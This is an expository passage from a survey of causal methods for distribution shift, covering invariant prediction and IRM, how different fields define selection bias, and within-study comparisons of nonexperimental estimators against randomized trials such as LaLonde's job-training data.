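A method that reports only the covariates it can confidently identify as causes makes poor predictions. If all the environments are alike, it uses no covariates at all. Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues (2015), in *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning*, run similar tests but keep the set of covariates with the lowest prediction error among those that pass, even if it includes some that are not causes. They assume that covariate shift holds for some subset of the covariates, which is weaker than assuming it for all of them.

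A simple example shows how much accuracy a rule loses by discarding an unstable covariate. Let pay equal schooling plus noise, and let train travel equal γ times pay plus noise. Schooling and both noise terms have a variance of 1. In the training cities γ is 1, and the best rule for predicting pay there is half of schooling plus half of train travel. The table gives the average squared error in a new city.

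| γ in the new city | Schooling only | Schooling and train travel |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.875 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| −1 | 1 | 3.5 |

The rule that uses train travel is better if the new city resembles the old ones and much worse if the relation reverses. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues prove that the rule based on the invariant set has the smallest worst-case error over all the environments in which that set keeps its relation to the outcome. They also prove, for a model like this one, that this rule does better on average than pooling the data if γ varies around zero, or if it varies enough around some other value.

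The proofs assume that a set that was stable in the training environments will also be stable in the new one. Nobody can test this on the training data, and Rojas-Carulla and colleagues believe that no useful guarantee is possible without some such assumption. If γ is 1 in every training city, the data give no grounds for rejecting train travel, so the method will use it. In simulations with six covariates, the method beat pooling with more than four training environments and matched a regression on the true causes with more than five.

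Magliacane, van Ommen and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Adaptation by Using Causal Inference to Predict Invariant Conditional Distributions*, avoid assuming that stability carries over to the target. Their method also uses covariates, but not outcomes, from the target. It tests which variables are independent of each other, and an automatic theorem prover then checks whether a set of covariates separates the outcome from the change of environment in every causal diagram that fits the results. If no set provably does, the method makes no prediction. The researcher doesn't draw a diagram but must assume that the change of environment has no direct effect on the outcome.

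The method gave an answer for 121 of 200 simulated problems. It did better than ordinary feature selection when the shift was large, but seemed to do worse when the shift was small, because it discarded useful covariates for no benefit. In 1,000 problems built from blood measurements of mice with deleted genes, it gave no answer for 170 and did about as well as ordinary feature selection on the rest. It could handle only about seven variables on a laptop.

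*Preventing Failures Due to Dataset Shift* (Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2018) presents a method that, unlike the previous two, uses a selection diagram. The analyst marks the mechanisms that may change, and the method predicts the outcome as if the affected variables had been set from outside, which is what Pearl's do-operator represents. Suppose hospitals differ in how readily they give a painkiller to patients with an unrecorded risk factor for the disease. A method that can only drop covariates would have to drop the painkiller and also the patient's pain score, which depends on it. Subbaswamy and colleagues' method can keep both, because it removes only the part of the model that describes who gets the drug. The analyst has to supply the diagram even when the true one is unknown, as it was in the paper's own test on real data.

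### Invariant risk minimization

Choosing among covariates makes sense if each column in the data means something. In a photograph the covariates are pixels, and no subset of pixels is "the shape". Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) to learn the stable features instead. Their method, IRM, trains a network Φ that turns the input into features, and a classifier w that predicts the outcome from them. With R_e as the average loss in environment e, the aim is to

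minimize Σ_e R_e(w ∘ Φ), subject to: in every environment e, no other classifier on top of Φ has a lower loss than w

If a feature's relation to the outcome varies, the best classifier will vary too, so the condition should force Φ to leave that feature out. It is too hard to impose directly. The practical version, IRMv1, fixes the classifier as multiplication by 1 and adds a penalty:

minimize Σ_e [ R_e(Φ) + λ × (slope of R_e(w × Φ) in w, at w = 1)² ]

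The slope is zero if scaling all the predictions up or down a little would not reduce the loss in that environment.

Colored MNIST is the standard test. It uses images of handwritten digits, and the task is to tell 0–4 from 5–9. A random 25% of the labels are flipped, so a model that uses only the shape can be right at most 75% of the time. Each image is also coloured red or green, and the colour matches the label 90% of the time in one training environment, 80% in the other, and only 10% in the test environment. Ordinary training reached about 87% accuracy in training and 17% in the test, because the network had learned to use the colour. Invariant risk minimization (IRM) reached about 71% in training and 67% in the test.

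IRM needed careful tuning to get this result. *Fishr* (2021) reports that Arjovsky and colleagues chose the settings by a random search over 50 trials, and that the penalty weight λ was about 91,000 after a warm-up of 190 steps. *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020) applied the original code to a different set of coloured digits, with environments defined in two ways, and IRM never beat ordinary training. In *The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (2022), IRMv1 with a standard penalty had a loss of 0.69 in training and test on both versions of Colored MNIST, the same as a model that gives every image a 50% chance of each label. Such a model has a penalty of exactly zero, because its logit is always zero and multiplying it by any number changes nothing.

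### Too few environments and too weak a condition

IRM can also fail even with perfect tuning and unlimited data. In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020), Rosenfeld and colleagues analyse a model in which the input mixes stable features with environmental ones, whose relation to the label varies between environments. When the mixing is linear, IRM is guaranteed to discard the environmental features only if there are more training environments than environmental features.

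With too few training environments, IRM can select a classifier that relies on unstable features. Suppose two environmental features have the same amount of random variation everywhere. For images of the positive class, their averages are 2 and 1 in one environment, and 1 and 2 in the other. For the negative class the signs are reversed. Each feature has an unstable relation to the label, but their sum looks stable because it averages 3 for the positive class in both environments. A classifier that uses the sum meets IRM's condition and has a lower training loss than one that uses only the stable features, so IRM selects it. In a new environment the sum might average −3 for the positive class. A third training environment, where both features average 1 for that class, would show that the sum is unstable, and no other combination of the two features would be stable across all three environments.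 Each environment rules out roughly one such combination, and photographs may contain thousands of incidental features.

If the mixing is nonlinear, extra environments may not be enough. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a model that uses only the stable features near the training data and the environmental ones everywhere else. Its penalty is close to zero because the penalty depends only on training examples. On test data far from the training data, which IRM was meant to handle, the model behaves like one from ordinary training.

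Kamath and colleagues, in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021), found a different fault, which comes from the gap between the full condition and IRMv1. It appears even in a version of Colored MNIST with two binary inputs, shape and colour. Suppose the labels are +1 and −1, the loss is squared error, and shape matches the label 90% of the time. Colour matches the label 80% of the time in one training environment, 75% in the other, and 10% in the test environment. The table compares three models.

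| Model | Average training error | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| IRMv1 with a penalty of zero | 0.32 | 0.76 |
| Shape only | 0.36 | 0.36 |

The IRMv1 model predicts 0.96 in the direction of the shape if shape and colour agree, and 0.29 if they disagree. Scaling these predictions would not reduce the error in either training environment, so the penalty is zero. Among images where shape and colour disagree, the average label in the direction of the shape is 0.38 in one environment and 0.50 in the other. This model fails the full condition, which allows any classifier on top of the features, because the best classifier differs between the environments. IRMv1 misses this difference because it checks only a single scale factor. The resulting model is worse than one trained in the ordinary way.

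With the original 25% of labels flipped, only the model that uses shape alone and the useless constant model pass the IRMv1 check in this two-input version. The flaw appears only if shape predicts the wrong label less than about 15% of the time. So the success on Colored MNIST depended partly on how noisy its labels were.

### The return to transport theory

Starting in 2024, Jalaldoust and Bareinboim applied selection diagrams to domain generalization, which is prediction in a domain not seen in training. *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (2025) studies how large a given classifier's average loss could be in the target domain, based on the source data and a selection diagram that covers all the domains. If these don't determine the loss, they may still limit it to a range, like Manski's bounds.

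For Colored MNIST, the diagram would have one S-node, pointing to colour. A rule that follows the shape is wrong 25% of the time in every target that fits the diagram, while a rule that follows the colour could be wrong anywhere from 0% to 100% of the time. A developer can choose the classifier with the lowest worst-case error without finding a perfectly invariant one, but someone has to know that colour is the only thing that may change.

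*Transportability without Graphs* (2025) uses a Bayesian method to look for covariates that separate the outcome from whatever differs between two domains, without requiring the researcher to draw a causal diagram.

The search for causes has also become more practical. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues' search of every covariate set took under two seconds for 10 covariates but was not feasible for 30, which form more than a billion sets, so they used a greedy search with no guarantee. *Bayesian Invariance Modeling of Multi-Environment Data* (2025) gives each covariate an on–off indicator and infers from the data which covariates belong in the invariant set. *Convex Mixed-Integer Programming for Invariant Predictions from Multi-environment Data* (2026) restates the search as an optimization problem.

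*Causal Learning with the Invariance Principle* (2026) proves that two environments besides the original can identify the whole causal diagram, if the diagram has no loops, the mechanisms stay the same across environments, and each variable's noise can be recovered from its value and its causes. This doesn't contradict Rosenfeld and colleagues' much larger count of environments, because here the researcher has recorded the variables themselves, whereas IRM has to construct its features from a mixture.

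What changes between environments matters more than how many there are. *What Environment Invariance Identifies* (2026) assumes, like Peters and colleagues, that no environment alters the mechanism that produces the outcome. It shows that interventions on the outcome's causes are what distinguish the full set of causes from its subsets. In the two-city example, the difference in train travel shows only that train travel is an unreliable predictor of pay. The researcher can identify schooling as a cause because the cities also differ in schooling.

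## What each field means by selection bias

The seven approaches use many of the same terms with different meanings. Two researchers may agree on what went wrong in a study and how to correct it, but disagree about whether to call the problem selection bias. Most of the meanings depend on whether two variables share a cause or an effect.

### Common causes and common effects

Confounding occurs when a treatment and an outcome have a common cause. For example, people who carry matches get lung cancer more often than people who don't, because smokers are more likely to do both (Hernán, Hernández-Díaz and Robins, 2004, *A Structural Approach to Selection Bias*). Analyzing smokers and non-smokers separately would remove the association.

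A collider is a common effect of two variables. Looking only at cases with one value of a collider can create an association between its causes. Berkson (1946) pointed this out for hospital patients in *Limitations of the application of fourfold table analysis to hospital data*. For example, in a hypothetical population where diabetes and gallbladder disease are unrelated but each makes a hospital stay more likely, the two diseases can be associated among hospital patients.

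| | Population | Share admitted | In hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both diseases | 100 | 75% | 75 |
| Diabetes only | 900 | 50% | 450 |
| Gallbladder disease only | 900 | 50% | 450 |
| Neither | 8,100 | 10% | 810 |

In the population, 10% of people have gallbladder disease, whether or not they have diabetes. In the hospital, 14% of diabetics have it (75 of 525), compared with 36% of patients without diabetes (450 of 1,260). The rates differ because patients without diabetes must be in hospital for some other reason, and gallbladder disease is a common one. A doctor who saw only these patients might wrongly conclude that diabetes protects against gallbladder disease.

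The direction of the association depends on the admission rates. If the hospital admitted 75% of people with both diseases and 10% of everyone else, 45% of its diabetics and 10% of its other patients would have gallbladder disease. This may be why accounts of Berkson's bias differ. *A potential outcomes approach to selection bias* (Kenah, 2020) describes a positive correlation, while *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* describes negative ones.

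Colliders may explain some puzzling medical findings. Smoking raises the risk of rheumatoid arthritis, but some studies of people who already have the disease found that it progressed no faster in smokers, or even more slowly. *A novel framework for classification of selection processes in epidemiological research* suggests that nicotine may reduce inflammation, or that patients who smoke may have fewer of the disease's other causes. If those causes also speed up the disease, smoking will look protective.

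Munafò, Tilling and colleagues (2017) argue in *Collider scope* that the associations found in an unrepresentative study can be misleading, because joining a study may itself be a collider. Researchers often trust these associations even when they accept that the study will give the wrong share of people with a disease.

### Economists on self-selection and missing outcomes

When economists evaluate a programme, they often use "selection bias" to mean that the people who chose it would have had different outcomes anyway. With Y₁ and Y₀ as a person's outcomes with and without the treatment T,

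E[Y₁ | T = 1] − E[Y₀ | T = 0] = E[Y₁ − Y₀ | T = 1] + (E[Y₀ | T = 1] − E[Y₀ | T = 0])

The last term is the selection bias. In the example where 300 women with more schooling volunteered for the training course, the equation is 27 − 17 = 4 + (23 − 17), so the bias is 6. An epidemiologist would call this confounding, because schooling affects both who takes the course and what they earn. Hernán and colleagues point out that econometricians sometimes use "selection bias" for what epidemiologists call "confounding by indication", as when doctors give a drug mainly to sicker patients.

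Winship and Mare describe Heckman's sample selection bias as arising when outcome data are missing non-randomly, given the covariates. This is close to the other economic meaning, selection into treatment. If a woman volunteers for treatment, we don't observe the wage she would have earned without it, much as, if she stays at home, we don't observe the wage she could get. Econometricians therefore use similar models for both problems.

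### Epidemiologists on whether a collider is required

Hernán and colleagues proposed that "selection bias" should mean the bias from conditioning on a common effect of two variables, where one is the treatment or a cause of it and the other is the outcome or a cause of it. They showed that many biases with separate names fit this definition. For example, suppose an HIV drug has no effect on the risk of AIDS, but its side effects make some patients leave the study, and severe illness also makes patients leave. Among the patients who stay, the treated are then less likely to be severely ill, so the drug looks protective, even in a randomized trial.

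Volunteering before random assignment can't cause this bias, because random assignment ensures nothing affects both the treatment and the decision to volunteer. So when a lottery assigns the course among the 600 working women, its estimated effect of 3 has no selection bias by this definition, although the effect for all 1,000 women is 2.5. The estimate does have selection bias under the traditional epidemiological definition, because the result in the sample differs from the result among everyone eligible.

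Sander Greenland had described a case with the same structure in 1977, in which patients dropped out for reasons unrelated to their treatment. Hernán (2017), in "Invited Commentary: Selection Bias Without Colliders", accepted that such cases can count as selection bias if the treatment has an effect. If the course had no effect on anyone, the lottery would correctly give an estimate of zero for both the sample and the population.

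Kenah's definition covers both cases. For most studies that follow people over time, it says there is no unmeasured selection bias if

S^x ⊥⊥ D^x | (X, C)

Here X is the treatment a person actually received, S^x is whether she would enter the study if given treatment x, and D^x is her outcome under x. The symbol ⊥⊥ means "is independent of". C is a set of recorded characteristics, which must also be enough to remove confounding. This means that among people with the same treatment and characteristics, entering the study must be unrelated to the outcome. (Kenah has a second condition for studies that recruit people by disease.) The course lottery meets the condition if the researcher records schooling. The condition can fail even when there is no bias, for instance if nobody recorded schooling but the course raised everyone's pay equally.

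Haidong Lu and colleagues separated the two problems in a 2022 classification. Mathur and Shpitser (2024) explain in *Simple graphical rules for assessing selection bias* that type 1 selection bias makes the estimate wrong for the people studied, and type 2 arises if the effect on those people differs from the effect on the population. These are roughly failures of Campbell's internal and external validity, restricted to differences between people. Banack, Mayeda and colleagues (2024) stress in *Collider stratification bias II* that an association created by a collider doesn't describe any population, not even the one studied. The lottery's estimate of 3, by contrast, is at least correct for the 600 workers.

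Mathur and Shpitser also show that "the people studied" is ambiguous if the treatment affects who is in the sample. Suppose the course changes nobody's pay but draws 100 more women into work, at 13 an hour. The workers' average falls from 20 to 19. A lottery would estimate this fall without bias, and an employer might want to know it, but it is not an effect on any woman's pay, because the two averages describe different groups. Lee faced this problem with the Job Corps, and his trimming method gives bounds on the effect for people who would have worked with or without the training.

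Epidemiologists still use "selection bias" in different ways. *Causal Inference in Clinical Research*, a primer for clinicians, explains selection bias mainly through colliders, while *Target Trial Emulation and Bias Through Missing Eligibility Data* lists collider bias and selection bias as separate problems. In *Selection bias requires selection*, Lu, Gonsalves and Westreich (2023) distinguish between restricting a study to one level of a collider and adjusting for a collider in the analysis, both of which Hernán and colleagues had called selection bias.

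### Machine-learning authors on changes in the inputs

Liu and colleagues, in their survey of distribution shift and AI safety, say that selection bias occurs when the process of choosing training data makes the data unrepresentative. That description would include the problem Heckman worried about, in which unrecorded factors affect both selection and the outcome, and p(y | x) usually changes too. But their formal definition of "individual selection bias" is the same as that of covariate shift, which excludes this problem. Zadrozny's earlier machine-learning work on sample selection bias used the term more broadly, covering all three of the statisticians' classes of missing data.

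Kenah also gives a definition for studies that only describe an association. It says there is no unmeasured selection bias if

S ⊥⊥ D | (X, C)

If X and C together are the model's inputs, this condition is missingness at random. So when it holds and the inputs differ, Liu and colleagues would say that the sample has selection bias, while Kenah would say that it has none given the recorded variables.

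Others have tried to standardize the names for types of shift. In 2012 Jose Moreno-Torres and colleagues proposed three main ones for classification problems:

- Covariate shift, a name they reserved for problems where the input causes the label.
- Prior probability shift: p(y) changes and p(x | y) does not, in problems where the label causes the input. The two clinics with different rates of disease but the same rate of coughing among the sick are an example.
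- Concept shift: the relation between input and label changes.

They treated sample selection bias as a cause of shift, not a type of shift. Liu and colleagues also classify shifts by cause, but their three main categories are selection bias, spurious correlation and label shift. Label shift is now the more common name for prior probability shift, a change in the distribution of y.

### Generalizability, transportability and external validity

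Biostatisticians following *Bayesian Propensity Score Predictive Inference for Extending Trial Findings to Target Populations* would call the step from the 600 workers to all 1,000 women generalizability, and the step from the city to a rural district transportability. The paper uses "covariate shift" to mean only that the covariates differ between trial and target. In machine learning, the definition also requires that people with the same covariates would have the same outcomes on average, which the paper treats as a separate assumption.

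Whether the lottery's result has external validity also depends on the definition, even if everyone agrees on the numbers. For Lu and colleagues it does not, because the effect is 3 among the workers and 2.5 in the population. Kenah counts a study as having external validity if adjusting for recorded variables is enough to carry the result over to the population, so for him the result has it if the researcher recorded schooling. Pearl and Bareinboim would call the effect transportable, but not directly transportable. Shadish, Cook and Campbell would probably say that the causal relationship generalizes, because the course raises pay for both groups of women.

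| Field | Term | Meaning | Equivalent elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economics | Selection bias | People who choose a treatment would have had different outcomes anyway | Confounding |
| Econometrics | Sample selection bias | Outcomes are missing for reasons related to their unrecorded causes | Missing not at random |
| Epidemiology (structural) | Selection bias | The analysis conditions on a common effect of treatment and outcome, or of their causes | Collider bias, type 1 selection bias |
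| Epidemiology (traditional) | Selection bias | The association in the study differs from the one among everyone eligible | Types 1 and 2 together |
| Machine learning | Individual selection bias | p(x) changes and p(y \| x) does not | Covariate shift, missing at random |
| Machine learning | Concept shift | p(y \| x) changes | An S-node pointing to the outcome |
| Machine learning | Label shift, prior probability shift | p(y) changes and p(x \| y) does not | A difference in how common a disease is |
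| Biostatistics | Generalizability | Extending a trial's result to a population that includes its participants | External validity |
| Biostatistics | Transportability | Extending it to a population that does not include them | External validity |
| Causal diagrams | Transportability | The data and diagram determine the effect in the target | Identification |

The equivalents are approximate. For example, selection on unrecorded factors usually changes both p(x) and p(y | x), but some authors use "concept shift" only when p(y | x) alone changes.

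### One diagnostic model in several vocabularies

Suppose a developer trains a model on the 1,785 patients in the hospital table to estimate the risk of gallbladder disease from whether someone has diabetes. The model estimates 14% for diabetics and 36% for everyone else, and it would be accurate for other patients from the same hospital. A public health agency then uses it on the general population, where the risk is 10% for both groups.

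An epidemiologist would call the failure selection bias in the structural sense, because hospital admission is a common effect of diabetes and gallbladder disease. An econometrician would call it sample selection bias, because gallbladder disease itself affects who is in the data. A statistician would say that the diagnoses of people outside the hospital are missing not at random. Campbell's followers would question the model's external validity, and would question internal validity only if someone claimed that diabetes prevents gallbladder disease.

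A machine-learning researcher would see that p(y | x) differs between the hospital and the population and might call this concept shift. It isn't "individual selection bias" as Liu and colleagues define it, and reweighting, the usual remedy for that bias, would make the estimate worse. Among the hospital's patients, 29% have gallbladder disease. Reweighting them to match the population's share of diabetics raises this to 34%, because it gives more weight to the non-diabetics, whose rate in the hospital is especially misleading.

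Now suppose the hospital admitted half of all diabetics and 10% of everyone else, whether or not they had gallbladder disease. The model would correctly learn that 10% of each group has gallbladder disease. Liu and colleagues' definition would count this as selection bias because diabetics are overrepresented among the hospital's patients, but an epidemiologist would see no bias in the relation between the two diseases.

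In the original case, researchers from all these fields could accept the same correction. If they knew the admission rates for all four groups, they could divide each hospital count by its rate and recover the population counts exactly. The hospital's records don't contain those rates, because calculating them requires knowing how many people outside the hospital have each disease.

### Which disagreements remain

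Whether a bias is called "confounding" or "selection bias" often makes no difference to the analysis. Hernán and colleagues imagine a study of whether physical activity prevents heart disease, carried out only among firefighters. People who like exercise are more likely to become firefighters, and so are people from certain family backgrounds, which also affect the risk of heart disease. The researchers have to adjust for family background under either name. A causal diagram does show, however, that a study of the general population would not need this adjustment.

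In other studies, the analyst needs to distinguish confounding from collider bias, whatever they are called, to choose a method that works. HIV patients with a low count of CD4 cells, a type of immune cell, are more likely to receive treatment, and earlier treatment raises the count. Comparing only patients with the same count removes the confounding of later treatment, but it creates collider bias for earlier treatment, because the count is a common effect of that treatment and the underlying severity of the disease. Weighting patients by the inverse of the probability of the treatment they received avoids both problems.

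The dispute over whether selection bias requires a collider mostly disappears once researchers specify the population in which they want to know the effect. Specifying the population also resolves part of the dispute between Campbell and Cronbach, who defined "internal validity" differently, though they would still disagree about how to spend a limited budget.

Translation also doesn't settle what to assume about unrecorded factors. To correct the diagnostic model without the admission rates, an econometrician in Heckman's tradition might look for something that affects admission but not disease, such as distance from the hospital. Someone following Rubin might collect more covariates until admission seemed unrelated to the missing diagnoses. Manski would start with the range the data allow. If the researcher knows only that 525 of the 10,000 people are hospital patients with gallbladder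 disease and that 8,215 people are outside the hospital, the share with the disease could be anywhere from 5% to 87%. These approaches can give different answers from the same data, and the choice between them depends on what the researcher can credibly assume about the people outside the hospital.

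## Whether statistical correction can replace an experiment

Heckman, Rubin and Manski each make assumptions about people whose outcomes nobody saw. Researchers can sometimes check such assumptions by testing a correction on a question that a randomized trial has already answered. In this check, called a within-study comparison, they keep the people who received the treatment in the trial but replace the control group with people from an ordinary survey. If the correction works, the estimate should match the trial's result.

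Let T be the treated group's average outcome, C the control group's, and S the survey group's after correction. The trial's estimate is T − C and the substitute's is T − S, so the error is

(T − S) − (T − C) = C − S

A within-study comparison uses the same treated group in the experimental estimate and the corrected one, so that group cancels out when the two are subtracted. The comparison therefore tests whether a correction can make survey respondents look like people who applied for a programme and lost the lottery.

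### The National Supported Work programme

LaLonde's *Evaluating the Econometric Evaluations of Training Programs with Experimental Data* (1986) is the best-known comparison of statistical correction with an experiment. It used the National Supported Work Demonstration, which ran at ten American sites in the mid-1970s and gave temporary jobs to people who struggled to find work. The program admitted former drug addicts, former offenders, high school dropouts, and women on Aid to Families with Dependent Children (AFDC), a cash benefit for poor families. These women had to be unemployed, have worked at most three of the previous six months, have no child under six, and have received AFDC for 30 of the previous 36 months.

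Administrators randomly assigned qualified applicants to the programme or to a control group, which received nothing from it. Participants had a guaranteed job for 9 to 18 months, in crews of three to five that met often with a counsellor. Some of the Hartford crews worked at a gas station and others at a printing shop.

In 1979 the women who had won a place earned $4,670 on average and the controls earned $3,819, an effect of $851. In 1978 the men who had won a place earned $5,976 and the controls earned $5,090, an effect of $886. (All LaLonde's amounts are in 1982 dollars.) These benchmarks are uncertain, with 95% intervals of about $250 to $1,450 for women and about −$50 to $1,820 for men. Some outcomes are also missing, because interviewers reached only 72% of the treated group and 68% of the controls scheduled for an interview at 27 months. LaLonde thought that any resulting bias was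 probably small.

### LaLonde's estimates without the control group

LaLonde drew his substitutes from two national surveys, the Panel Study of Income Dynamics (PSID) and a version of the Current Population Survey (CPS) matched to Social Security earnings records. The people in them were much better off. Men in the PSID group had earned $19,056 in 1975, compared with $3,066 for the men in the programme. The table gives some of his estimates of the programme's effect, in dollars a year.

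| Method | Women, PSID | Women, CPS | Men, PSID | Men, CPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randomized trial | 851 | 851 | 886 | 886 |
| Difference in later earnings | −3,357 | −3,363 | −15,578 | −8,870 |
| Same, adjusted for age, schooling and race | −2,143 | −2,650 | −8,067 | −4,416 |
| Difference in earnings growth | 3,097 | 3,578 | 425 | 1,714 |
| Adjusted for all recorded variables, including earlier earnings | 2,097 | 1,041 | −1,228 | −805 |
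| Heckman's two-step method | 1,129 | 1,102 | −1,333 | −22 |

When LaLonde used the experiment's control group, the same methods gave estimates between $833 and $883 for women and between $662 and $899 for men. The wide disagreement in the table therefore comes from the comparison groups and from how each method tries to correct for them.

The two-step method's estimates depended on which variables LaLonde left out of the earnings equation. They ranged from $439 to $1,747 for women and from −$1,333 to $213 for men. For men, the correction term was negative and statistically significant, which suggests that those most likely to join had lower earning power than their records implied. The method detected selection but did not correct for it enough. LaLonde judged that it did no worse than the simpler regressions and might do better, a milder verdict than the one his paper is usually remembered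 for.

A method could also give an estimate close to the right answer by accident. With a comparison group of PSID women on welfare, adjusting for age, schooling and race gave an estimate of $870, which was $19 from the benchmark. But the same adjustment left a gap of about $1,500 between the two groups' earnings in 1975, before the programme began. LaLonde thought few econometricians would report the $870, because the method had visibly failed to make the groups comparable.

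### Testing estimators on earlier earnings

Econometricians who defended nonexperimental methods argued that researchers can reject some faulty methods without knowing the trial's result. If a method finds an "effect" on earnings before the programme started, something is wrong with it. Heckman, Hotz and Dabós (1987), in *Do We Need Experimental Data To Evaluate the Impact of Manpower Training*, had already argued for more optimism about these methods. Heckman and Hotz (1989), in *Choosing among alternative nonexperimental methods for estimating the impact of social programs*, objected that critics of these methods had never systematically discussed how to choose among competing estimators. They reported that simple specification tests eliminated the estimators that disagreed with the experiment.

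One comparison group in LaLonde's own data is a problem for this approach, because it passed every test that the real control group passed and still overstated the programme's effect by about $2,100. It consisted of 118 women in the PSID who were on welfare in 1975 and not working when interviewed in 1976. They had earned $937 in 1975, against $895 for the programme's participants, and the estimates varied little across methods. But in 1979 these women earned only $1,602, while the controls earned $3,819. LaLonde described the two groups as nearly the same, although the survey women were 41 on average and the participants 33. The controls had also applied for a jobs programme, which may reflect a wish to work that no survey recorded.

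Imbens and Xu (2024), in *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods*, gave another reason why few researchers had adopted the tests. The tests can rule out poor estimators, but several of the remaining ones may fit the earlier data about equally well while relying on different assumptions, and the tests offer no clear way to choose among them.

### Dehejia and Wahba's comparable men

Dehejia and Wahba (1999), in *Causal Effects in Nonexperimental Studies*, blamed the comparison groups. They estimated each man's propensity score, here his probability of being a programme participant rather than a survey respondent. They then discarded every respondent whose score was below the lowest score among participants, which removed 1,333 of the 2,490 men in the PSID and 12,611 of the 15,992 in the CPS. They compared participants with the remaining respondents who had similar scores.

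Dehejia and Wahba wanted two years of earnings from before the training, because people often enter training after an unusually bad year. That limited them to 185 of LaLonde's 297 treated men and 260 of his 425 controls, for whom the trial's estimated effect was $1,794. Their propensity-score estimates ranged from $1,473 to $1,774. Simple differences in means on the same data were −$15,205 with the PSID comparison group and −$8,498 with the CPS comparison group.

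The point estimates look more precise than they are. Nearly 100 of the 185 participants had scores above 0.8, compared with only 7 PSID men. When Dehejia and Wahba matched each participant to his nearest counterpart in the PSID, they used only 56 different men as matches for all 185. One of their PSID estimates, $1,608, had a standard error of $1,571, so its 95% interval runs from about −$1,500 to $4,700. An estimate that uncertain could easily have missed the benchmark by $1,000 even if the method's assumptions were correct.

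The results also depended on the second year of earnings. Without the 1974 figures, the estimates from dividing men into groups by score fell to between −$1,023 and $482 for the PSID comparison groups, while those for the CPS groups stayed between $1,234 and $1,588. Dehejia and Wahba concluded from this that a researcher without a trial can try several comparison groups, and if the estimates differ, the recorded variables probably don't account for all the relevant differences.

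### Which men were in the sample

In *Does Matching Overcome LaLonde's Critique of Nonexperimental Estimators?* (2005), Jeffrey Smith and Petra Todd challenged the result. They found that propensity-score estimates were highly sensitive to both the variables in the score and the subsample. The experimental estimate also varied, from $886 for LaLonde's men to $1,794 for Dehejia and Wahba's and $2,748 for a smaller group assigned early in the programme.

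Dehejia and Wahba used only information from before the programme to decide which men to keep, so the comparison of treated men with controls remained fair. But their rule changed who was in the study. In 1975, 60% of their treated men were unemployed, compared with 37% of LaLonde's. Imbens and Xu confirm that success with Dehejia and Wahba's sample doesn't carry over to LaLonde's original male sample, where most modern estimates are negative.

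Dehejia replied that researchers must specify a new propensity score for each combination of treated and comparison groups, and that Smith and Todd had reused scores he and Wahba designed for other samples. This is a fair objection to some of Smith and Todd's tests, but the 1974 earnings of the excluded men are still missing.

Smith and Todd got the best results by matching men on the propensity score and then comparing the growth in their earnings instead of the level. They thought this worked best because it removes differences that stay constant over time. The survey men lived in different labour markets from the men in the experiment, and the surveys measured earnings differently. Social Security records, for example, only include earnings up to the taxable maximum, and LaLonde notes that 21% of the men in the matched CPS file were at that limit in 1976.

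### Why modern estimators agree with one another

Imbens and Xu reran the comparison with methods mostly developed after 1986, including machine-learning and doubly robust estimators. They trimmed the samples so that each participant had comparable men in the survey. With CPS men as controls, the estimates clustered around the trial's benchmark, which had become $1,911 because trimming removed 21 participants. With PSID men, the benchmark for the trimmed sample was $306 and all the estimates were negative, although the standard errors were too large to establish that they differed from the benchmark.

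Before trimming, the PSID estimates ranged from $4 to $2,420. Trimming brought them much closer together but no closer to the true effect. All the methods estimate the same quantity, the difference in earnings between participants and survey men with the same recorded characteristics. That difference equals the effect on participants plus any selection bias, in the economists' sense, that remains after adjustment.

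If the recorded characteristics leave out something that matters, every method has the same error, so ten methods can agree on a wrong number. Their agreement is good evidence that the result doesn't depend on assuming a linear relationship or a normal distribution, and such dependence was a large part of what worried LaLonde. It is very weak evidence that no important factor went unrecorded.

Imbens and Xu then looked for the error with a placebo test, which applies the estimators to earlier earnings. They treated 1975 earnings as the outcome and adjusted for the remaining characteristics, including 1974 earnings. The trial data gave estimates close to zero, as they should, but the CPS and PSID survey comparisons both gave large negative ones, even after trimming. This does not prove that the main estimates are wrong, because the main analysis adjusts for 1975 earnings and the placebo test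 can't. But it leaves no good reason to trust them, and a researcher without a trial would have had only those estimates to rely on.

A method that gets the average effect right can still get the effects for particular kinds of men wrong. In the trial data, the estimated effects for men with different characteristics ranged from −$236 to $3,817. With the untrimmed CPS sample, they ranged from −$5,667 to $7,102, and over a quarter of the men appeared to lose from the programme, even though the average matched the benchmark. Imbens and Xu conclude that Dehejia and Wahba's subsample with CPS controls, on which most methodologists test new estimators, seems to be an outlier. If so, a method's success on it is weak evidence that the method will work for another programme.

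### Other programmes and medical trials

Evidence from other job programmes is mixed too. In 2003, Steven Glazerman, Dan Levy and David Myers re-examined twelve within-study comparisons of welfare, training and employment services. Nonexperimental estimates were sometimes close to the trial's result but often differed enough to matter for policy. Some design choices reduced the error, but no combination consistently eliminated it.

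In *Characterizing Selection Bias Using Experimental Data*, Heckman, Ichimura and colleagues divided selection bias into three parts. The first arises because the comparison group lacks people like the participants, the second because researchers give the wrong weight to the comparable people it has, and the third because of selection on unrecorded factors among comparable people. In their data, the third part was a small share of the total but still substantial relative to the programme's effect. Any method performed much better if the comparison group came from the same labour market as the participants, answered the same questionnaire and had similar characteristics.

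In medicine, researchers often use health records to emulate a trial. They apply its eligibility rules, start follow-up when patients begin treatment, and compare the results. Observational studies had suggested that hormone therapy after the menopause protected women from heart disease, but a large randomized trial, the Women's Health Initiative, found somewhat more heart disease among treated women. In 2008 Hernán and colleagues reanalysed one of the observational studies as if it were a trial. They concluded that differences in time since menopause and length of follow-up could largely explain the remaining disagreement. Much of the original error came from the design of the analysis rather than from unrecorded traits.

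In 2023 Shirley Wang, Sebastian Schneeweiss and colleagues reported the largest set of emulations, which used American insurance claims to emulate 32 drug trials. The correlation between the trials' results and the emulations' was 0.82. It was 0.93 for the 16 trials that the claims data allowed them to copy closely and 0.53 for the rest, although they made this division post hoc. These results are much more encouraging than LaLonde's, but the tasks differ. Many of the emulations compared two groups of patients who had sought treatment for the same disease and were starting different drugs, whereas LaLonde compared people who had applied for a last-resort jobs programme with the general population.

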